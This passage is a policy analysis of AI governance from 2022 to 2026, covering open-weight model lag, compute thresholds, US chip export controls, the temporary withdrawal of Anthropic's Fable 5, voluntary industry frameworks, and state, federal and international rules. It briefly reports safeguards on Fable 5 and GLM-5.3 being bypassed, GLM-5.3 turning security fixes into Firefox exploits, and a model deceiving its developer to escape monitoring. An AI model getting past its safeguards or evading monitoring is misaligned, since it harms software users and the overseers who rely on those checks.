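The measured lag also depends on the choice of questions. Developers can train on published test questions, on purpose or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, similarly found GLM-5.2 well below Claude Opus 4.6 on a software test whose questions had not leaked, although AISI had found the two comparable on short hacking tasks. The three-month figure may therefore understate how far open-weight models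 lag.

Even a model six months behind can do damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) point out in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview only five months earlier because it could build sophisticated attacks by itself. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the Firefox experiment is independent evidence for their main point.

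### How a scarce capability becomes common

Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), according to Epoch AI research cited by the online reference page *Compute & Hardware*. With a halving time of eight months, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

Computing power is also getting cheaper. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months while their hardware cost doubled every year, so each dollar bought about 26% more computing power per year. Combined with the trend above, this would cut the cost of a fixed capability by a factor of about 3.6 a year. A model that cost $100 million in computing to train in early 2024 would cost about $2.2 million by early 2027.

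Distillation is a shortcut that needs less research: a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights, and its requests can look much like a paying customer's. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's questions, and similar abilities alone don't prove copying. Because distillation requires a stronger model to copy, it is better at keeping a developer close to the leader than at putting it ahead.

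Stealing a model's weights would be faster than any of these. The thief would have no lag and would need only enough chips to run the model. The published lags can't include theft because they start from the day a developer makes its weights public.

These forces may explain why a large advantage in chips has not produced a long lead. Chinese companies own a small fraction of the world's AI compute, yet one of them made the best open-weight model. Amazon, one of the largest owners, released an open-weight model in December 2026 that was 175 days behind. This counts somewhat against the optimistic reading. However, smuggled chips and compute rented abroad narrow the real gap in resources, and Amazon may not have given the project its best people or most of its chips.

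### How long a training threshold lasts

Better algorithms gradually undermine any rule that applies only above a fixed amount of training compute. Suppose a capability takes *C* operations when a developer first achieves it, the rule covers runs above *T* operations, and the compute needed falls by a factor *f* each year. After *t* years the capability takes *C*/*f*<sup>*t*</sup> operations. The rule stops covering it after

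*t* = log(*C*/*T*) / log *f*

years. With *f* at 2.8, a capability that first took ten times the threshold drops below it after about 27 months. The range of estimates for algorithmic progress makes a large difference.

| Compute first needed | Halving every 5 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the threshold | 5 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 10 times the threshold | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |
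| 100 times the threshold | 33 months | 53 months | 93 months |

Regulators could keep a given capability covered by lowering the compute threshold every year. If the compute needed for that capability halves every eight months, a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to fall to about 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> in five years, and the rule would then apply to many more developers. A fixed threshold is a reasonable way to watch the leading companies as long as their training runs keep growing, but it does little to keep a particular dangerous ability scarce.

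Open-weight models usually arrive much sooner than 27 months. The developer may still have to report the training run if it is large enough and the developer's government requires such reports. But people who download the finished model do no training, so no training threshold applies to them.

### Computation after the main training run

Training thresholds also miss what a model gains while it runs by writing out more intermediate reasoning, trying several approaches and checking its own work. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on hacking tasks that take human experts 3.1 hours. Researchers reran the tasks it had failed, using the same weights and a limit of 10 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), and the figure rose to 10.5 hours. Some of that gain may be luck, because only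 the failed tasks were rerun.

Developers can also improve a model with further training after the main run. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains come from this later training. A computation threshold would cover such improvements only if the rule added the computation used in later training to the original total.

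Running thousands of long attacks at once would still take a data center or cloud account that a regulator could watch. But each Firefox attack cost about as much as a laptop, which is far too little to attract attention.

### Two stages of one technology

The optimistic and pessimistic readings may both be right about AI at different times. While a company is training a frontier model and keeping its weights private, the capability depends on a few companies, many chips and some of the largest buildings in the world. Some months later, another developer publishes the weights of a model about as good, and nobody can recall them. Running the largest open-weight models still takes expensive servers, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within about a year. This repeats with each new capability, so at any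 moment the newest abilities may be governable, as uranium is, while last year's are as hard to control as the encryption software PGP.

How long only a few developers have a capability is less certain than the published lags suggest. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score privately before they release anything, in which case the concentrated period starts earlier than his dates show. When it ends depends on whether Moonshot and Z.ai keep publishing their best weights. If they stopped, the open-weight lag would grow even if the two companies were as close to the leaders as before.

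Nobody has measured how much of the followers' speed comes from distillation and how much from their own research. If distillation accounts for most of it, American companies could lengthen their lead by limiting who can collect their models' answers. Such limits would achieve little if the followers mostly find better algorithms themselves, and only a shortage of chips could then slow them down.

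## Attempts since 2022 to restrict access to chips and models

The United States has tried to limit China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and it began restricting access to models in June 2026. These policies resemble natural experiments, in which an outside event changes conditions abruptly and researchers compare the results with what happened before or elsewhere. The comparison is rough because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls.

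### How much an event should change anyone's mind

The likelihood ratio that historians apply to letters and minutes can also score these episodes. It multiplies the odds an analyst started with:

odds after = odds before × (probability under the optimistic reading / probability under the pessimistic reading)

Suppose an analyst in 2022 gave the optimistic and pessimistic readings even odds. She thought there was an 80% chance that China would own less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 if the optimists were right about chips, and a 40% chance if the pessimists were. A share below a tenth is therefore twice as likely on the optimistic reading, and seeing one raises her confidence in that reading from 50% to 67%. She then reads that smugglers are taking chips to China. She had put the chance of some smuggling at 95% on the optimistic reading and 99% on the pessimistic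 one. Her confidence falls only to 66%, because even dramatic news is weak evidence when both sides expected it.

Few optimists or pessimists published probabilities in 2022. Anyone who now judges their views against these episodes has to guess what each side would have predicted, while already knowing what happened.

The security entrepreneur Dave Aitel is a partial exception. *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI* was his response to a US rule of January 2020 on software that recognizes objects in aerial images. He thought the rule described almost any machine learning program and would achieve little, because the more uses a technology has, the harder it is to control one of them. He thought export controls work best when they set a numerical limit, such as the size of a chip's features, and when buyers can't easily recreate the product or get it elsewhere. This implies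 that controls on chips had a fair chance of working and controls on generally useful AI software had a poor one.

### The chip rules and the ways around them

The October 2022 rules required a license to sell China any chip that exceeded set limits on both computing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. This stopped sales of Nvidia's best products, the A100 and H100. Nvidia soon offered China the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly and so stayed within the rules. The Commerce Department restricted those chips too in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a weaker one, the H20. With the numerical limits that Aitel favored, companies knew clearly what the rules required, but Nvidia also knew exactly how good a chip it could still sell.

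The United States also controls some goods made abroad with American components or technology. According to Geopolitechs' *China's new export control regulations*, these rules have effectively kept ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron from selling their advanced chipmaking equipment to China.

In 2025 the United States both tightened and loosened its controls on chip exports. The Biden administration issued a rule in January capping chip exports by country, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possible replacements, ranging from worldwide licensing to controls aimed at smuggling hotspots such as Southeast Asia. The Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, then agreed that summer to allow them in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could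 sell China the much stronger H200 for a 25% share.

Trade bargaining also affected the rules. The Chinese trade scholar Cui recounts in *Chinese Top Trade Expert* that a September 2025 rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by blacklisted ones, and that China announced its own measures ten days later. Washington suspended the rule for a year that November as part of a truce. Nvidia's sales and China's ability to retaliate seem to have contributed more to the loosening of 2025 than any Chinese substitute for the chips did. Fear of losing foreign customers also did much to end key escrow in the 1990s.

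### Smuggling and China's share of computing power

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That many chips would add only modestly to the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, but would be enough for nearly five clusters of 29,000 chips, each able to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 100 days. Smuggling on this scale therefore leaves China as a whole far behind but could supply several developers.

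Chinese companies have also had legal ways to use advanced chips, such as renting computing power abroad. The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?* describes Commerce Department guidance meant to stop them from obtaining advanced chips through overseas subsidiaries. The guidance covers only future purchases, so existing data centers can keep running.

Nvidia's 2023 estimate that China and other restricted destinations accounted for 20 to 25% of its data-center revenue gives a rough baseline for judging the controls. Only about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China. That drop fits the optimistic reading, but American companies' enormous spending on data centers would have reduced China's share even without controls. The controls probably reduced it further, but nobody can say by how much.

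American AI companies are ahead of their Chinese rivals, but the cause is less clear. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne, says the controls have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic in the lead while Chinese companies find workarounds.

### What DeepSeek's release showed

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that worked through problems step by step about as well as OpenAI's o1. A week later, Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion in a single day. Many commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed.

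Much of the shock came from the reported cost of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek had trained it on 2,048 H800 chips for about 2.79 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour comes to $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier research, failed experiments, salaries and the price of the chips. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, so V3 is better evidence of the gap in the first rules than of what a strict ban would have done.

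Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, argued that month that V3's cost was about what the steady fall in training costs would predict, and that the controls had become more important. A remark by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is stronger evidence for this view. He told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips. Liang would have been much less likely to say this if the controls had no effect on DeepSeek.

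The pessimists' best point is that DeepSeek-V3's training run fell far below the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. It took roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. A regulator watching only for runs above that threshold would have missed it, even with full access to Chinese data centers.

The lag of open-weight models shows no clear trend between 2024 and late 2026, which is awkward for both sides. People who thought chips decided everything should have expected Chinese models to fall further behind as American companies built much larger clusters, while those who thought the controls were useless should have expected the gap to close. Chinese developers may have made up for missing chips by copying the answers of American models, in which case judging the controls by the lag understates their effect.

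### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive work. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

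According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It imposed this restriction through an "is informed" letter, which places a license requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. The department had used the same tool to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The two sides disagree about the danger. Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said this made a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic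 tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order took two products off the market without reducing the hacking ability available worldwide.

The government lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often.

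Optimists can cite this episode because a single letter removed a frontier model from worldwide use in one evening and its developer strengthened the safeguards before bringing it back, while pessimists can point out that the ban lasted only 19 days. Rozenshtein notes that the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a delay could weaken confidence in the American AI industry. The think tank CEPA argues that the ban hurt people defending computer networks while Chinese competitors gained ground, and Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* warns that limits on American models will drive foreign customers to those competitors.

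The shutdown gives little evidence for one reading over the other, since both accept that a government can give orders to a company inside its borders. Horowitz and Kahn, among the firmest critics of nuclear-style control, recommend domestic regulation. The quick reversal would be better evidence if its cause were clear, but either the repaired safeguard or the government's interest in protecting its industry could explain it.

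### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The order may also have exceeded the government's powers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a question to Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. The Commerce Department has classed cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and it decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as receiving it. The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation. But the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct their source code.

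The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it. A company challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before the government lifted it.

Controlling the export of weights would fit the law better, as Rozenshtein argues, but it would reach few people besides Anthropic's foreign employees. It would also fit badly once a developer has published the weights, since the export rules exempt software already in wide circulation. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court decisions have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. The government's legal power is therefore clearest over weights that companies already keep private.

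### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the head of the NSA to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory license.

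Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began on June 26 with a preview for about 20 companies, which Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes as approved by the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* states only that OpenAI had told officials which companies were taking part, and adds that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

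Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare) and makes the argument at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress). Each step was limited, but a request is hardly voluntary when the company receiving it has just seen a rival lose its best products. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. Conner fears a president could use such a system to reward friends and punish critics, and he wants Congress to replace it with public rules and judicial review.

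His description seems right but incomplete. OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway, since it wanted good relations with the government and expected a full release within weeks. But the letter to Anthropic made refusing much riskier.

A secret framework is also a poor test of whether advanced AI can be governed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the government issued the June order without formal testing or an agreed threshold for danger. Without a stated threshold, nobody can check whether the government is restricting a particular capability or just delaying particular companies.

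### Stopping a company and stopping a capability

The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 19 days, and those on GPT-5.6 lasted 12. Open-weight models trail the leading closed models by months, so neither set of restrictions lasted long enough to show whether a capability would have spread while American companies withheld it.

A better test began in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations. About five months later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which had similar hacking ability. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but the leading closed models did better, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out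 complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

The pessimists' forecast about spread came true quickly in this case. Optimists can still point out that during the five months, organizations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, which is the kind of preparation Sastry and colleagues wanted delay to allow. But the benefit depends on how many users of that software had installed fixes by September.

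Z.ai was also on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to a named foreign firm. The listing didn't stop the company from building GLM-5.3 or giving it away. A government's power to stop a named company therefore appears to end roughly at the limits of its jurisdiction. The US government could switch off an American company's model in hours, but it could only make it harder for Z.ai to get chips and other supplies.

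This evidence does not settle whether governments could keep a capability from spreading if they tried. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A test would require the leading companies to withhold a capability for a year or more while governments enforced strict chip controls and blocked distillation. If open-weight developers still matched the capability within six months, that would be strong evidence for the pessimistic view.

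### China's draft controls

China's government is best placed to keep Chinese weights from circulating. On October 16, 2026, it proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its list of export controls. The proposal would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve defense, core government work or critical information systems, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

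The draft would not affect most of the existing trade in models. It exempts technology that developers have already released openly, offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports, and doesn't cover foreigners who use Chinese models through websites or apps. The American order of June 12 treated that kind of remote use as an export.

Optimists can cite the draft as a sign that China also considers some AI technology controllable and worth controlling. The commerce ministry gave the misuse of AI to write malicious software as one reason for the draft. Pessimists can reply that the exemptions protect the channel through which capabilities spread. Both sides could have predicted a draft like this, so it is weak evidence for either view.

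A decision to stop publishing the best weights would be more informative. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Such limits would lengthen the open-weight lag for a reason unrelated to American policy.

### American companies that run Chinese models

After an investigation, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives concluded that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published their joint report on November 20. The chairmen compare the models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set up a $5 billion program to replace. They argue that a model could be harder to remove,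 because a company can download it, modify it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports the lawmakers' investigation as finding that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so a regulator looking for payments to China would not have detected this use.

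The chairmen warn that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). DoorDash, however, estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, which is expensive but much less so than rebuilding a telephone network.

The chairmen also write that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect American models' answers. They see this as a reason for stronger controls, but a pessimist could see it as evidence that American companies can't control access even to models they keep on their own servers.

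The government could still change how large American companies use these models, since Airbnb and DoorDash answered the committees' questions and would presumably obey a ban. It has far less influence over people who hide from it. The chairmen themselves cite an attacker who breached several South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, reportedly with a freely available hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

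## Laws, company promises and international talks, 2023 to 2026

Export controls limit who can have a chip or a model. Most other rules that governments and companies wrote between 2023 and 2026 govern how developers behave. Some only require a company to disclose what it is doing, while others could stop it from releasing a model. The difference matters because the dispute over governability is mainly about restriction, not disclosure.

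### The pause that nobody took

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

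No leading company paused. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

Pessimists can fairly cite the proposed six-month pause as a failure, but it is weak evidence about whether a pause was possible. Only a handful of companies then had enough chips for the training runs it would have covered, and most of them were American, so compliance would have been relatively easy to check. The proposal failed because the companies didn't want to stop and no government made them.

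### Promises to stop, and promises to hire auditors

Companies were more willing to make promises about safety. In July 2023 seven of them told the White House that they would test models before release and protect unreleased weights. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further, each agreeing to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. But the companies set their own thresholds, and nobody could penalize them for exceeding one. The signers included Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, which later released GLM-5.3 with safeguards that simple techniques could defeat. That may not have broken its promise, since Z.ai set its own threshold.

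Anthropic had made a stronger promise in September 2023, when it committed to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, arguing that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace of development. Four months later it called for a globally coordinated slowdown or pause (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). The two positions are consistent if stopping alone achieves nothing, but they also let the company keep building while it waits for others to agree.

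Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by pressing on whatever the others do. A promise that binds only one company doesn't change the others' incentives. Companies sometimes stop for their own reasons, though. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach in July 2026 had forced the company to pause its training.

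That month 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

The White House responded to the growing alarm with another set of promises from companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord that Trump called "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire outside auditors and set up board committees to read the auditors' reports. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to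 turn these steps into law over time, but the administration preferred at the time to work with the companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

In December the companies agreed to form safety-monitoring teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Amazon and Microsoft have not signed.

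The distinction between voluntary and mandatory rules has also become less clear. In October the White House task force on AI told companies that they must report and fix security incidents involving their models, calling this a national security obligation. Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force's statement gave no penalties or means of enforcement. A company that ignores the demand risks displeasing the government, which matters more since the export order of June 2026, but it is unclear what law the company would be breaking.

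### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect a year later. Developers that offer such a model in the EU must document it and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of these models must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

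Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict or recall a model, although the AI Act sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. The Act's threshold is a tenth of the usual American one, yet DeepSeek's V3 would still have fallen below it. The Commission can add smaller models to the list. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months, but it left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged.

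In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required AI developers to assess their models' risks, adopt safeguards and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a disaster before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous.

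Later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. But they can change the framework if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days, so the law would not prevent a company from withdrawing a promise as Anthropic did.

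New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of its RAISE Act, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after lawmakers agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's law. Illinois went further than either state by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Audits make it harder for a company to depart from its published framework, but they don't make the framework stricter.

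| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Tests, risk reduction, incident reports | Yes, within the EU |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Safeguards and audits | Yes |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published framework, incident reports within 15 days | No |
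| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's, plus yearly audits from 2028 | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Evaluations by independent organizations | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Government approval before release | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards, liability | Yes, and it could limit development |

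The laws have changed what companies publish more clearly than what they build. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, even though the US government had opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Many companies had started writing such frameworks before any law required them, so the laws may have done more to sustain the practice than to create it. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of the three state laws call that summer's incidents a "warning shot" and write that the question of how to protect the public has become more urgent.

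### Six months in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought overriding state laws made it harmful on balance.

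The draft was broader than state law in some ways and narrower in others. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one of mass casualties or enormous damage from a single incident. The federal draft didn't require a single incident, so it could also cover harm that builds up gradually. But it left out developers with revenue of $50 million or less, and its list of safety incidents omitted cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

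Trahan's FRONTIER Act followed in July. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) summarized its first version as covering models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used in any later substantial modification. Counting the later operations would help to cover models such as GLM-5.3, which ordinary thresholds can miss.

By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Senators were proposing measures as different as a mandatory kill switch and a ban on superintelligence, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported no timetable for a vote on any of them.

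By December three serious proposals were under consideration. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license for each release. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It is also the only measure in the table that would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow or how many resources go into developing frontier models.

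Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. Mozilla estimated that the length of task the best models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. If that continues, they will handle tasks about ten times as long by the time those measures begin.

### An election in which AI was on some ballots

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expected them to hold up to 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes most bills require. Hashim predicted that a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models would pass in the first few months of 2027.

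But President Trump keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each house, so on Hashim's figures, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to join them. Without the president's support, they can still use investigations, spending talks and votes on nominees, powers that Franzen (2026) lists in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*.

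It is unclear how much voters cared about AI itself. Hashim thinks AI decided few races. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Both could be true, because people can care about AI and still vote for the party they always choose. The poll question also combined AI with data centers, which people may oppose because of electricity prices.

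The local results were much clearer. Gage counts 41 local ballot measures on data centers, 40 of which went against the industry. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-center capacity.

### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

Governments have held a series of AI summits since November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. Their declaration, which both the United States and China signed, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but required nothing of the signers. The next summit, in Seoul, produced the company promises. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. CSIS finds that international meetings have shifted from safety toward investment and AI adoption.

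The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, exempts national security, and sets no limit on how capable a model may be.

Agreements between the United States and China have mostly been commitments to talk. In 2024 the two countries agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its account of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. China was vaguer about the dialogue but affirmed that AI must remain under human control. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes these steps as confidence-building measures, which help rivals avoid misunderstandings,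 rather than arms control, because they have no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's development.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement.

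### Law came quickly, but limits on capability didn't

The optimists' best evidence from this period is how quickly regulation arrived. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect less than two and a half years after the pause letter, and California's law followed five months later. By comparison, the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after the first atomic bomb. The EU and California laws apply to some of the world's richest companies, which have broadly accepted the duty to publish frameworks.

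Pessimists can answer that no law in force limits what a model can do or how fast developers can improve it. The restrictive parts of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act never became law, while the disclosure rules survived. One would expect this from the encryption disputes of the 1990s, when companies fought hardest against rules that threatened their sales.

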